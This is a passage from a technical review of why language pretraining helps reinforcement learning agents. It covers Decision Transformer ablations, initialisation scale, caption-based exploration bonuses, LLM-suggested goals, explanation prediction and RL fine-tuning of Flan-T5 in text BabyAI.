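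where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is close to 1 if samples that had similar activations before fine-tuning still do afterwards, and close to 0 if that pattern has gone.

In GPT-2 and ImageGPT, the activations before and after fine-tuning had low similarity in almost every layer. The similarity was higher in the random network, especially in the first half of its layers. Takagi concludes that GPT-2 does not succeed by reusing its old representations. This is probably true of the activations, but GPT-2 could still be reusing its old computations. Before fine-tuning, the new input layers turn joint angles into arbitrary vectors, so GPT-2's activations at that point represent nothing it learned from text. After fine-tuning, its layers could apply the same operations to better inputs and produce very different activations.

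Another possibility is that GPT-2 fits the recordings better. Takagi tested this by estimating the mutual information between a layer's activations and either the inputs or the correct action. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The random network's activations held more information about both, so a closer fit does not seem to explain GPT-2's higher score. These estimates are rough because they come from a small auxiliary network trained on only 100 samples. The recordings also come from a half-trained policy, so copying them more exactly would not necessarily raise the return.

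The weights and the activations changed in different ways. GPT-2's and ImageGPT's weights changed little during fine-tuning, while the random network's changed more. The two findings are compatible because a change in the first layers alters the input to all the later ones. Takagi suggests that the unchanged weights could contain something useful from pretraining. But ImageGPT barely learned to move even though its weights changed little, so stability alone does not show that a network has useful knowledge.

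Takagi looked for a reason in the gradients, which give the direction in which each sample would change the weights. If the gradients of two samples point in opposite directions, an update that improves the prediction for one makes it worse for the other. Takagi measured this conflict by the lowest cosine similarity between the gradients of any two samples. After the first 2,500 updates, the conflict was greater in both pretrained networks than in the randomly initialized one.

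By this measure, GPT-2's weights should be harder to train than random ones, yet GPT-2 does as well as the random network on two robots and better on the third. The measure uses only the most conflicting pair out of 50 samples, so it may be a poor guide to training as a whole, but it still complicates the idea of easier optimisation.

### Why ImageGPT may have failed

ImageGPT's gradients were also unusually large. Training used gradient clipping, which shrinks the gradient $g$ of the whole network whenever its length exceeds a limit, here 0.25:

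$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{0.25}{\|g\|}\right)$$

Suppose one group of weights has a gradient of length 10 and all the others together have one of length 0.1. The total length is about 10, so clipping it to 0.25 multiplies every gradient by 0.025, and the gradient of the other weights falls to 0.0025. Without the first group, it would have stayed at 0.1. In ImageGPT, the first layer normalisation produced most of the total, so clipping may have made the gradients for the rest of the network too small to be useful.

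To check, Takagi trained ImageGPT without clipping for ten epochs of 2,500 updates. It predicted the recorded actions much more accurately, but its return hardly improved, so clipping seems to be a minor cause at most. One reason may be that the optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, which largely cancels any constant shrinkage.

Takagi leaves the main cause open. Rothermel and colleagues' results depended heavily on the learning rate, so trying a lower one for ImageGPT is an obvious next step. Until someone does, poor tuning remains a possible partial explanation for ImageGPT's failure.

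### Removing the context

In the most informative of these experiments, Takagi gave the network only the current timestep instead of the usual 20. With the first seed, GPT-2 scored 83.7 on Hopper, while the random network scored −0.2, no better than a random policy. The two networks were nearly equal on the other robots, where GPT-2 scored 47.7 on HalfCheetah and 69.0 on Walker2d, and the random network scored 49.0 and 69.1.

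The near equality on Walker2d did not hold up with a second seed. These are the averages of two seeds:

| Robot | GPT-2, 20 timesteps | Random, 20 timesteps | GPT-2, 1 timestep | Random, 1 timestep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79.5 | 67.7 | 81.3 | −0.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 48.4 | 48.6 | 47.9 | 49.2 |
| Walker2d | 71.2 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 35.6 |

The random network scored 69.1 on Walker2d with the first seed and averaged 35.6 across both, so it must have scored about 2 with the second. It therefore failed in three of its six runs without context, while GPT-2 succeeded in all six.

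Takagi suggests that GPT-2 learns well without context because it already has "context-like information" from language pretraining. It is unclear what this information could be. Text can't have taught GPT-2 where the robot's leg was a moment ago. GPT-2 also can't make much use of attention patterns learned from text, because it sees only the current return-to-go and state before choosing an action.

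Easier optimisation is a simpler explanation. The current state must contain enough information to control Hopper, since GPT-2 did so from that state alone, and the feedforward network in CQL also controls these robots from one moment at a time. Takagi suggests that the random network also failed because Hopper's return-to-go gives less information about the right action than it does on the other robots, so a network needs the history more. But GPT-2 also lacked the history and still controlled Hopper.

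Removing the context may also make training harder for reasons unrelated to memory. A Decision Transformer predicts every action in the sequence it receives, so a batch of 64 sequences contains 1,280 predictions when each sequence has 20 timesteps, but only 64 when each has one. Takagi kept the other settings the same, so each update without context uses a twentieth as much data and is noisier. GPT-2's weights may tolerate this better at the chosen learning rate. Training with larger batches and a separately tuned learning rate would show whether the random network can learn the task without context.

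### One pretrained block and its attention

To find out where GPT-2's advantage comes from, Takagi replaced one of the random network's 12 blocks (an attention layer with its feedforward layer) with the corresponding block from GPT-2 and trained the result on Hopper without context. Any single pretrained block improved learning except the second, which left the network behaving much like a fully random one. This contrast was weaker on the other two robots, though the second block again helped little.

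Takagi concludes that every block but the second contains useful context-like information. But it would be odd if 11 blocks had each learned the same skill separately, and if any one of them worked when the network's other 11 blocks were random. A more modest explanation is that one block with suitably scaled weights lets the rest of the network start learning. Testing this against Takagi's explanation would require inserting a block of random weights with the same mean and spread as GPT-2's.

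*Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) supports the modest explanation with tests on Mamba, a language model that processes text without ordinary attention. The researchers copied the weights of a single pretrained layer into every layer of a new network. With some of Mamba's layers, this made it much easier for the new network to learn to copy text. But networks whose starting weights came from a hand-written formula, with no pretraining, did about as well as a fine-tuned Mamba on strings of 50 characters. The benefit of a pretrained layer can therefore come simply from good starting weights.

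Takagi also measured how far back each block attends. If position $i$ gives position $j$ the attention weight $a_{ij}$, its attention distance is

$$d_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,|i-j|$$

Attention distance is how far back a position attends on average, so a position that splits its attention equally between itself and the element four places back has a distance of 2. Over the first four epochs of training without context, the average distance in GPT-2 hardly changed, except in the second block and, on HalfCheetah, the third. It changed a lot in the random network. The blocks whose distances hardly changed were also the ones that helped, so Takagi infers that GPT-2 benefits from a way of using context that it acquired in pretraining.

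Takagi measured these networks' attention distances on stretches of 20 timesteps but trained them on one timestep at a time, so attention to distant positions could not have affected what they learned. GPT-2 probably kept its attention distances because its weights changed little, and the measurements do not show that keeping them improved the policy.

IID pretraining casts further doubt on the idea, because it improved both the small Decision Transformer and CQL even though its data has no context to learn from. Pretraining can therefore help without supplying context-like information. Takagi's account could still hold for GPT-2, since those gains came from much smaller networks and did not extend to the medium datasets. Pretraining a network of GPT-2's size on IID data and then training it on Hopper without context would test the account directly.

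### How much the scale of the weights explains

If good starting weights matter most, some of the benefit should be available without pretraining. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* gives the best evidence for this, though on text, code and chemistry tasks, not reinforcement learning. The researchers used T5-Small, a 60-million-parameter language model, and removed more and more from its pretraining. They expressed each result as a share of the gain from pretraining on ordinary text, averaged over six tasks.

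Pretraining on a trivial exercise instead of text gave 65% of the gain from pretraining on text. In the exercise, the network copies a sequence but drops any repeated element, so "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b". Random weights that matched only the mean and standard deviation of each trained weight matrix still gave 39%. Using one common scale for the whole network gave almost no gain in most cases, so the differences in scale between parts of the network seem to matter.

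Finally, they left the weights at their ordinary random values and changed a single number. Layer normalisation brings the signal to a standard size and then multiplies it by a scale $\gamma$, which normally starts at 1. In the networks pretrained on synthetic tasks, the scale before the attention layers had mostly fallen below 0.4. So the researchers tried starting it lower:

| Task | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.2$ | $\gamma = 0.1$ | Pretrained on text |
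|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 18.9 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 35.8 |
| Commands to formal code (MTOP) | 38.6 | 56.4 | 32.5 | 81.0 |
| Questions to formal code (WebQSP) | 25.8 | 30.6 | 28.9 | 82.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 16.0 | 28.2 | 23.5 | 77.4 |
| Translation between programming languages | 57.6 | 57.0 | 57.6 | 61.2 |
| Predicting chemical ingredients | 39.0 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 43.5 |

On summarisation, a value of 0.2 closes 55% of the gap to pretraining, and on MTOP it closes 42%. The paper reports an average of 21% over all six tasks. The same value closes less than a tenth of the gap on WebQSP, even though WebQSP resembles MTOP, and it barely helps with programming languages or chemistry. Lowering the value to 0.1 makes performance on MTOP worse than with the default.

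A short calculation suggests why such a small change can matter. If the signals $x_i$ and $x_j$ leave normalisation with scale $\gamma$, the attention score between them is

$$\frac{(\gamma x_i W_Q)(\gamma x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}} = \gamma^2\,\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.2 multiplies every score by 0.04, so attention starts almost evenly spread instead of concentrating on arbitrary positions. The values also shrink to a fifth, so untrained attention layers disturb the signal less.

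Layer normalisation also mattered in the earlier experiments. A frozen GPT-2 reached 23% on MNIST when Lu and colleagues trained only its output layer, and 96% when they also trained the layer normalisation. A gain that looks like transfer from language may therefore depend a good deal on the strength of the signals entering each layer.

However, the statistics do not explain 61% of the benefit of pretraining. Some of that could come from content, since most of the six tasks involve language. Only 10,000 updates on Wikipedia gave 77% of the full gain, more than any of the synthetic tasks did. Pretraining on text was also better than synthetic pretraining on programming languages and chemistry.

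### Copying the arrangement with a formula

Weights can also help through their arrangement, which a mean and a standard deviation don't capture. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, looked for simple patterns in transformers pretrained on images and wrote them into new networks by formula:

$$W_Q W_K^\top \approx \alpha_1 Z_1 + \beta_1 I, \qquad W_V W_{\text{proj}} \approx \alpha_2 Z_2 - \beta_2 I$$

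$W_V$ and $W_{\text{proj}}$ produce the values and the output of an attention layer. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ contain random numbers, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the Greek letters are constants that scale each term. The identity matrix in the first formula makes positions with similar signals attend to each other. Because the signals include position embeddings, neighbouring positions also tend to attend to each other. The minus sign in the second formula makes each position subtract a little of what it attends to, which may help to detect edges in an image.

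On CIFAR-10, the formula raised the accuracy of a 12-layer network from 86.7% to 91.4% without any pretraining. Trockman and Kolter got 91.2% by copying the attention weights and position embeddings from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, so in this case the formula worked as well as the real weights. The comparison leaves out the feedforward layers, which *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) covers. On ImageNet itself, the formula added up to 4.1 points with a simple training procedure but only about half a point with one designed for these networks, apparently because the better training already provided much of the same benefit.

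The formula helps much less with language than with images. On WikiText-103, it lowered perplexity from 28.87 to 28.21, a reduction of 2%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing among. The pattern in GPT-2's weights is less clear than in those of image networks, and its signs are often reversed. Imitating the reversed signs brought no improvement. The success with images therefore doesn't show that a formula could replace GPT-2's weights in a policy.

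More recent work suggests that simple substitutes have limits. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained a larger language model, with 400 million parameters, on patterns from cellular automata before ordinary text, then tried to get the same benefit from the formula and from the statistics of the pretrained weights. The formula brought a marginal improvement at best, and the statistics recovered only a minority of the gain. The rest of the gain can't come from linguistic content, since the data was not language, but it must depend on something more specific than scale.

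Whether the same holds for policies is an open question. Later work such as *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines the attention heads of pretrained policies. LaMo's control with random frozen weights tests the effect of GPT-2's weights as a whole, so it can't separate their scale from their arrangement. Hopper without context would be a good setting for separating the two, because the gap there is about 80 points. Training from random weights with GPT-2's means and standard deviations, at a learning rate tuned for them, would show how much of that gap is due to scale.

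## Language as a guide to exploration and explanation

In the robot and household experiments, the policy's own weights came from a language model. Language can also help an agent that starts from random weights, by determining which situations count as new, which goals the agent pursues or what else it learns to predict. Pretrained policy weights can't explain why such an agent becomes easier to train. Experiments from 2021 to 2023 suggest that descriptions help largely because they sort situations into categories that people use. An agent can learn those categories even if it doesn't know what any of the words mean. A language model's knowledge of words matters most when the model chooses the agent's goals.

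### Two views with one description

When rewards are rare, an agent that acts at random may never earn one. A common remedy is to train it on the task's reward plus a bonus for reaching new situations. The hard part is deciding what counts as new. Suppose an agent looks at a bed and a teddy bear from the door, walks to the window, looks at them again, and then picks up the bear:

| View | Image | Caption | Arbitrary label |
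|---|---|---|---|
| From the door | New | You can see a bed and a teddy. | 17 |
| From the window | New | You can see a bed and a teddy. | 17 |
| With the bear in hand | New | You are holding a teddy. You can see a bed. | 42 |

A simple bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has met the same situation so far. If the agent counts images, each of the three views gives a bonus of 1, and the agent could keep earning bonuses by walking around the bed. If it counts captions, the views give bonuses of 1, 0.71 and 1, so the agent earns more for picking up the bear than for looking at it again.

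Counting the arbitrary labels gives the same bonuses, because two views share a label whenever they share a caption. The agent gains nothing here from knowing what a teddy is. But the labels reflect human categories, since whoever wrote the captioning rules decided that the viewing angle doesn't matter and that holding something does.

Pretraining adds similarity between the categories. A pretrained text encoder gives "You can see a mug" and "You can see a cup" similar vectors, so an agent that has seen many mugs would get only a small bonus for its first cup. This could save time, or it could discourage the agent from approaching the one cup it needs. Arbitrary labels remove this similarity and keep the grouping. (Like the hashes in the text adventures, and unlike a vocabulary permutation, they also hide the words that two captions share.)

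### True captions and shuffled ones

In *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested novelty bonuses based on captions in two simulated 3D worlds. In Playroom, the agent has to lift an object, put one on a bed or a tray, or find a teddy bear or rubber duck in a house with several rooms. The simulator writes captions that list what the agent sees and holds. The policy never receives these captions, which affect only the bonus during training.

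Random network distillation measures novelty without counting. A trainable network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network, and its error is the exploration bonus. The error shrinks on inputs the agent has met often. When both networks received captions instead of images, the agent learned the lifting task 33% faster, and it had solved the putting task by the time the image-based agent began to learn it. Both networks started from random weights, so pretrained knowledge of words can't explain the difference.

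The captions might help only because there are far fewer of them than images. To test this, Tam and colleagues trained a network to caption what the agent sees and gave the agent a bonus of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct caption. The bonus is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

They then trained a second agent on shuffled captions. A fixed random network turned each image into a single number. They divided the range of these numbers into intervals and assigned one caption to each, choosing the widths so that every caption stayed about as common as before. A view of a bed might now always get the caption about a helicopter. The shuffled captions still group the images, but by accidental visual resemblance rather than content.

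The agent with true captions did better than the one with shuffled captions. Shuffled captions still beat the image-based bonus on the lifting task, so almost any coarse grouping seems to help a little. The agent with shuffled captions failed on the putting and finding tasks. Its failure on the finding task may reflect poor tuning, because the two agents' reported training settings are identical there, which would be unlikely if each had been tuned separately. The settings differ on lifting and putting, so poor tuning is a less likely reason for the failure on the putting task.

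This is good evidence that it matters how captions categorize the world, but it doesn't prove that the categories have to be human ones. The true captions come from the simulator's internal state, which identifies every object without error, while the shuffled ones come from pixels. The true captions also mention beds, trays and holding things, which are central to the putting task. A stricter control would randomly group the objects listed by the simulator, so that one label might cover beds and ducks and another trays and trains. An agent with those labels would have the same perfect perception without the human categories.

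### What pretrained encoders add

Tam and colleagues also measured novelty with pretrained networks, using a method called Never Give Up. The method stores vectors for the places the agent has been in the current episode and gives a larger bonus when a new vector is far from its nearest neighbours. In City, a simulated area of 270 by 270 metres, the agent's only task was to explore. The map has 1,024 squares, though the agent can't reach all of them.

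| Vector that measures novelty | Squares visited |
|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 60 |
| Visual features learned during training | 83 |
| Image network trained to classify ImageNet pictures | 111 |
| Image network trained on captioned pictures | 153 to 162 |
| Text network applied to the simulator's captions | 225 to 241 |
| The agent's true coordinates | 346 |

The captions nearly tripled the area the agent covered, even though they describe only what it is looking at and many places share a caption. It is unclear how much of the gain came from pretraining, because no version used arbitrary labels or an untrained text network in place of the pretrained one. Most of the gain might have come just from grouping places under the same caption.

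The rows for image networks are more useful here because those agents had no access to captions. A network trained on captioned pictures beat one trained on ImageNet, whose labels are also human categories but name only one object per picture. In Playroom, the ImageNet network helped with lifting and putting, where a single object matters, but made the agent worse at finding things in cluttered rooms. Caption-trained networks improved sample efficiency on all three tasks, by 50 to 70% on lifting and putting and by 18 to 38% on finding. Richer descriptions seem to give a better measure of novelty than single labels, though the networks were also trained on different pictures.

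The researchers gave a new agent fixed visual features from an agent that had finished training, but these features alone did not help it learn faster than an agent that started without them.

### Messages replaced by numbers

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct test of arbitrary labels. Its 13 tasks come from two sets of small game worlds. In MiniGrid, the agent looks for keys and opens doors on a grid, and the program emits a message such as "go to the red door" whenever the agent has done what the message describes. MiniHack is based on the dungeon game NetHack and has messages such as "You kill the minotaur!" Most messages are irrelevant to a given task. A typical MiniGrid task requires between 6 and 12 of the 652 possible messages.

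Mu and colleagues added messages to two existing exploration methods. In AMIGo, a teacher network sets goals for a student network and earns reward for goals that the student can reach but not too quickly. L-AMIGo replaces the original goals, which are positions on the map, with messages that the student has already triggered. NovelD gives a bonus for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one, and L-NovelD adds the same kind of bonus for messages. The networks that processed the messages had no language pretraining.

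The scores below are averages over the middle half of all runs, which limits the influence of very good and very bad runs. The highest possible score is about 1.

| Method | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| AMIGo | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| NovelD | 0.41 | 0.76 |

The gains were largest in the biggest worlds. On the largest version of one key-finding task, NovelD scored 0 and L-NovelD scored 0.88. The number of messages stays about the same as a map grows, so the messages leave out more irrelevant detail on larger maps. But a fixed reward for every message did worse than no bonus, because the agent kept triggering easy messages, for instance by walking into the nearest wall.

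Part of the gain in MiniGrid comes from the information in the messages rather than from using them to explore. The original methods did not receive the messages in MiniGrid. When the researchers gave the messages to every agent as an extra input, AMIGo's score rose from 0.62 to 0.88, while L-AMIGo scored 0.90. L-AMIGo still learned faster or more steadily on several tasks. In MiniHack, all agents had read the messages from the start, and the new versions still clearly outperformed the originals.

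For the control, the researchers replaced each complete message with a number, so "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2. L-NovelD did about as well as before, while L-AMIGo did 0.20 worse. The researchers call the numbered versions competitive and conclude that language helps in these tasks mainly by grouping states.

That conclusion fits L-NovelD much better than L-AMIGo. A loss of 0.20 leaves L-AMIGo with a score of about 0.64, only 0.07 above the original AMIGo's 0.57. L-AMIGo therefore keeps about a quarter of its gain after the change to numbers, and even that could be chance, since AMIGo's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.66.

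The difference between the two methods makes sense, because L-NovelD only has to recognise whether a message is new, and a number is enough for that. The student in L-AMIGo has to carry out the message, and it can learn more quickly to go to the red door if it recognises that the instruction resembles one about the yellow door. With numbers, it must learn each goal separately. But the networks learned this resemblance from shared words during the task, so L-AMIGo's drop in performance is no evidence that pretrained word meaning helps. If the researchers had permuted the vocabulary instead, L-AMIGo would probably have performed just as well.

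### Goals from a language model

The role of knowledge from pretraining is much clearer when a language model suggests what an agent should do. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) introduced the ELLM method and tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They gave the agent 260 possible actions, most of them pointless verb-noun combinations such as "drink furnace".

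At each step, a program describes what the agent sees and carries, and Codex, a language model from OpenAI, suggests goals such as "chop tree". When the agent acts, another program describes what it did. A pretrained text encoder $E$ turns this description $c$ and each suggested goal $g_i$ into vectors, and the agent receives

$$r = \max_i \cos\big(E(c), E(g_i)\big)$$

if this similarity exceeds a threshold, and nothing otherwise. Each goal counts only once per episode. The agent receives no reward from the game itself at this stage.

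ELLM agents unlocked about six of Crafter's achievements per episode. An agent rewarded for exactly the right goals unlocked nine, and methods that reward only novelty unlocked fewer than three. One of these novelty methods rewards any action that can be put into words, the first time the agent does it in an episode. Even "drink tree" earns a reward if the agent is facing a tree. This method keeps the division of behaviour into verbs and nouns but removes the language model's judgement about which combinations make sense. It performed less than half as well as ELLM, so human categories alone were not enough here.

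ELLM might also have an advantage simply because it rewards fewer actions. Its agents earned rewards for 21 different actions, 10 of them sensible. But 21 actions drawn at random from the 260 would include only about one of the 15 sensible actions Codex suggested.

Some of the knowledge came from the prompt, whose seven example suggestions covered 6 of the 10 sensible actions that earned rewards. In a preliminary test with only two examples, the share of good suggestions fell from 65% to 34%, yet the agent explored about as well. The two-example prompt also told the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft, so the method still relied on what the model had learned from text.

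ELLM is one of the better cases for linguistic content. Its language model stays frozen, so easier fine-tuning can't explain its advantage, and the agents it was compared with received the same text embeddings of their surroundings. But Du and colleagues did not test it with renamed words. A researcher could replace "tree" with "violin" throughout the prompt and translate the suggestions back before computing rewards. The agent's categories would stay the same, but the model could no longer use the word "tree" to infer that the object can be chopped. If linguistic content explains ELLM's advantage, this change should remove most of it.

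People seem to depend on such knowledge too. Du and colleagues cite an experiment in which people explored video games much less effectively once the designers had removed cues such as keys that look like keys.

The second test used Housekeep, where a simulated robot has to put away five misplaced objects. The language model classifies each pairing of object and place as right or wrong. It rejected at least 87% of the wrong places in every room, but accepted between 50% and 88% of the right ones, depending on the room. ELLM did better than the novelty methods in three of the four rooms before it had received any true reward, and its success rates were much higher in the two rooms where the model recognised at least 85% of the right places. This is what we would expect if the agent benefits from correct answers from the model, but four rooms are too few to establish a pattern, and the rooms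 contain different objects. The right places come from a survey of human opinion, so an agent that shares human habits will score well by design.

The model's errors in judgement also affect the agent. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone. When Du and colleagues replaced the program that describes the agent's actions with a trained captioning model, similarity between words caused further errors. An agent that chopped a tree was likely to receive a reward for chopping grass too, because the descriptions share words. An agent that chopped grass got no reward for it, because people had described the result as collecting a sapling. Performance fell with the captioning model but remained fairly good.

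Codex is several generations old, and Du and colleagues found that larger models gave much better suggestions. Current models would presumably make fewer of these mistakes.

### Learning to predict explanations

Agents can also be trained to predict language. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), Lampinen, Roy and colleagues placed an agent in a room with four objects and rewarded it for choosing the odd one out. For example, one object might be the only green one, while every shape, texture and position occurs twice. The agent has to compare all four objects to find which feature matters.

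During training, the agent also had to produce an explanation of its situation. When it was next to an object, the correct explanation listed the object's properties. After it made a choice, the correct explanation gave the reason for the result, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agent learned to generate these sentences from the same internal memory that its policy used, and did not receive them as input. It needed no explanations during testing.

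In a 2D world, agents with explanations chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 62% for agents without them. In a 3D world, the rates were 93% and 30%, and guessing would give 25%. The learning rate can't easily explain the gap in 3D, because Lampinen and colleagues tuned it separately for the two kinds of agent.

The explanations had to match the situation to help. When the researchers chose them at random from all possible explanations, the agents did no better than those trained without any, so the benefit did not come from the extra task of predicting sentences. Sentences that were true of the room but unrelated to the agent's behaviour still helped with the basic task, though agents learned more slowly. They did not help at all in a harder version, in which the agent had to change an object's colour, shape or texture to find out which of the three determined the reward. Training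 the agent to reconstruct its visual input did not provide the same benefit as explanations, even though that input supplies far more information than a sentence.

Another experiment shows that explanations can strongly shape what an agent learns. In training, one object had a unique colour, shape and texture, so all three features predicted the reward equally well. Some agents received explanations that mentioned only one of these features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

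| Feature | Agents that chose by it without explanations | Agents that chose by it when explanations named it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55% | 96% |
| Shape | 24% | 88% |
| Texture | 15% | 86% |

(The figures are shares of choices, averaged over three agents in each condition.)

All these agents received the same rewards, and only their explanations differed. An agent that would usually have relied on colour learned to rely on texture because its explanations mentioned texture. This is stronger evidence that agents take over human concepts than a higher score would be, because it shows that explanations can determine which of two concepts an agent learns when both fit the rewards equally well.

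None of this required the agent to know what any word meant. It started with no knowledge of language, so "striped" was just one of 1,000 possible outputs, and reassigning the words' numbers would have made no difference on average. Lampinen and colleagues expect that predictions without language could serve the same purpose if they picked out the same features. The agent did rely on people to decide that stripes, rather than colour, were worth reporting.

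An agent that learns a category this way learns only that category. It would need pretraining or further labels to connect "striped" with "lined", or "cup" with "mug".

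## Reinforcement learning on language models that act in text

ELLM's language model only suggested goals, and a separate network learned to reach them. A language model can also choose the actions itself, by assigning probabilities to their names. Its first attempts then depend on the meanings it has learned for those words. In the simulated house, renaming had little effect on performance after enough demonstrations, but a demonstration contains the right action whatever its name. An agent that learns from reward has to try an action before it can learn that the action works.

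Experiments from 2023 suggest that pretraining gives an agent that acts in text a large early advantage, partly because the command names are familiar. After training, the agent depends more on the exact names of its commands than on their meanings. For the much larger models of 2025 and 2026, there are good tests of renaming commands without further training, but very few with further training.

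### How a name affects exploration

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, let a language model score every command the agent may give. As for any text, the model's probability for command $a$ after prompt $x$, written $P(a \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of the command's tokens. The policy divides it by the total for all allowed commands:

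$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{P(a \mid x)}{\sum_b P(b \mid x)}$$

Suppose "turn right" is the command that earns the reward, and an experimenter renames it "dax". These numbers are invented:

| Command | Model's probability | Policy | Model's probability after renaming | Policy after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn left | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| turn right, later "dax" | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
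| four other commands together | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The agent needs five attempts on average to find the rewarded command when the command has its usual name, and 100 when it has the invented one. The chance of missing it in 20 attempts rises from about 1% to 82%. If the reward requires three such commands in a row, the agent succeeds once in 125 attempts with the usual names and once in a million with the invented ones.

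The low starting probability also slows learning after the first success. Let $p$ be the probability of the rewarded command, $z$ its log odds, and the reward 1 for this command and 0 for any other. The simplest method of learning from reward changes $z$ at each attempt by an average of

$$\eta\,p(1-p)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is $0.16\,\eta$ at a probability of 0.2 and about $0.01\,\eta$ at 0.01. With small steps, reaching a probability of 0.9 takes about six times as long from 0.01 as from 0.2. The whole delay comes before the probability reaches 0.2, and from there the two agents learn equally fast. Renaming could therefore make learning much slower without lowering the final score, unless training ends too soon. (Practical algorithms rescale rewards and limit the size of updates, so their ratios will differ.)

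A command with a long or rare name can start with a low probability even if no meaning has been lost, because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. This lowers the command's probability in every situation, so an experimenter could partly correct for it by dividing each command's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt.

### Learning to move through a grid of words

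Carta and colleagues used a text version of BabyAI, the grid of coloured objects from the encoding tests with GPT-2. The agent reads where things are, such as a yellow box two steps left and one step forward. Its six commands are turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. The tasks include going to an object, putting one object next to another, and finding the right key for a door. Each room contains eight irrelevant objects. The agent earns a reward only when it completes the task.

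The agent was Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters that had also been trained to follow written instructions. Carta and colleagues updated all of its weights with PPO for 1.5 million steps, using four seeds. Its success rate reached 80% after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A network of the same design whose transformer layers were not pretrained finished below 20%, as did a text-reading agent with about a million parameters. An agent that received the grid as numerical codes, which are easier to learn from, reached almost 40%.

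The network without pretraining barely learned, succeeding in 17% of episodes in a final test, compared with 15% for random commands. As with Hopper without context, this is a difference between learning and failing to learn, so it can't show how much of the pretrained network's success came from understanding English. The pretrained agent's high average mostly reflects success at going to objects and picking them up, and it found no reliable way to unlock doors.

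Before any reinforcement learning, Flan-T5 succeeded in 11% of episodes, no better than random commands. Its knowledge of words did not let it solve the tasks immediately, so it must have helped in another way, perhaps by making each reward more informative about similar situations.

### Words at the output

In a smaller experiment on the task of going to an object, with two seeds, Carta and colleagues varied which parts of the network were pretrained and how it chose commands:

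| Pretrained parts | How the network chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Scores the commands' names | Learns fastest |
| Everything except the output layer | New layer with one output per command | No better than networks without pretraining for about 250,000 steps, then overtakes them |
| Word embeddings only | New layer with one output per command | Learns slowly |
| Nothing | New layer with one output per command | About the same as with pretrained embeddings |
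| Word embeddings only | Scores the commands' names | Fails to learn |

The first two networks start with the same transformer layers, but the one with a new output layer loses its early advantage. Carta and colleagues suggest that the last transformer layer's output is organized for about 32,000 possible tokens, and that a new layer with six outputs needs time to learn to use it. Replacing the output layer also removes the starting probabilities that come from the commands' names, which could matter too. The network's sharp improvement later in training suggests that the transformer layers supply something useful even without those names. Pretrained embeddings made little difference on their own.

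The best evidence that word meaning helps exploration comes from adding useless commands. With only the three commands needed to reach an object, the pretrained agent was hardly ahead of the next best agent after 50,000 steps. With six useless commands added, including "sleep" and "think", it was ahead by 35 percentage points. The pretrained agent learned about as fast as before, while the others slowed down. Even before training, it gave high probability only to the movement commands when its goal was to reach an object, which it would have no reason to do if the commands were arbitrary labels.

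Carta and colleagues also trained an agent with the commands "turn left" and "turn right" swapped. It did worse at the beginning, but then learned about as fast as the ordinary agent. This suggests that training can quickly correct a wrong meaning. It is weaker evidence about commands with no meaning, because the swapped commands still look like ways to move, so the agent tries them often and soon learns what they do. With two invented names, it might rarely have tried either. Training with invented command names from the start would test this directly, but Carta and colleagues did not try it.

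On the same task, pretraining helped the Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters much less than the one with 780 million. Results from small models could therefore understate how much a larger model uses knowledge from pretraining.

### New words after training

The other tests changed the words only after training. These are the success rates in percent:

| Words in the test | Before training | After training | Random commands |
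|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 11 | 89 | 15 |
| New nouns, such as "tree" | 9 | 87 | 15 |
| Invented nouns and adjectives, such as "faze dax" | 11 | 88 | 15 |
| Synonyms for the commands | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| French commands, everything else in English | 26 | 15 | 30 |
| Everything in French | 3 | 2 | 30 |

(The French tests use only the task of going to an object, so their baseline is higher.)

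Invented object names barely reduced the agent's performance. The paper's main text mentions a 13% drop, but its detailed results show a fall from 89 to 88. In a shorter training run on the single task of going to an object, success fell from 82% to 74%. The small loss makes sense because the agent only has to match the words in its goal with those in the room description. Carta and colleagues conclude that the agent has learned to use the words for directions and distances, which did not change in this test.

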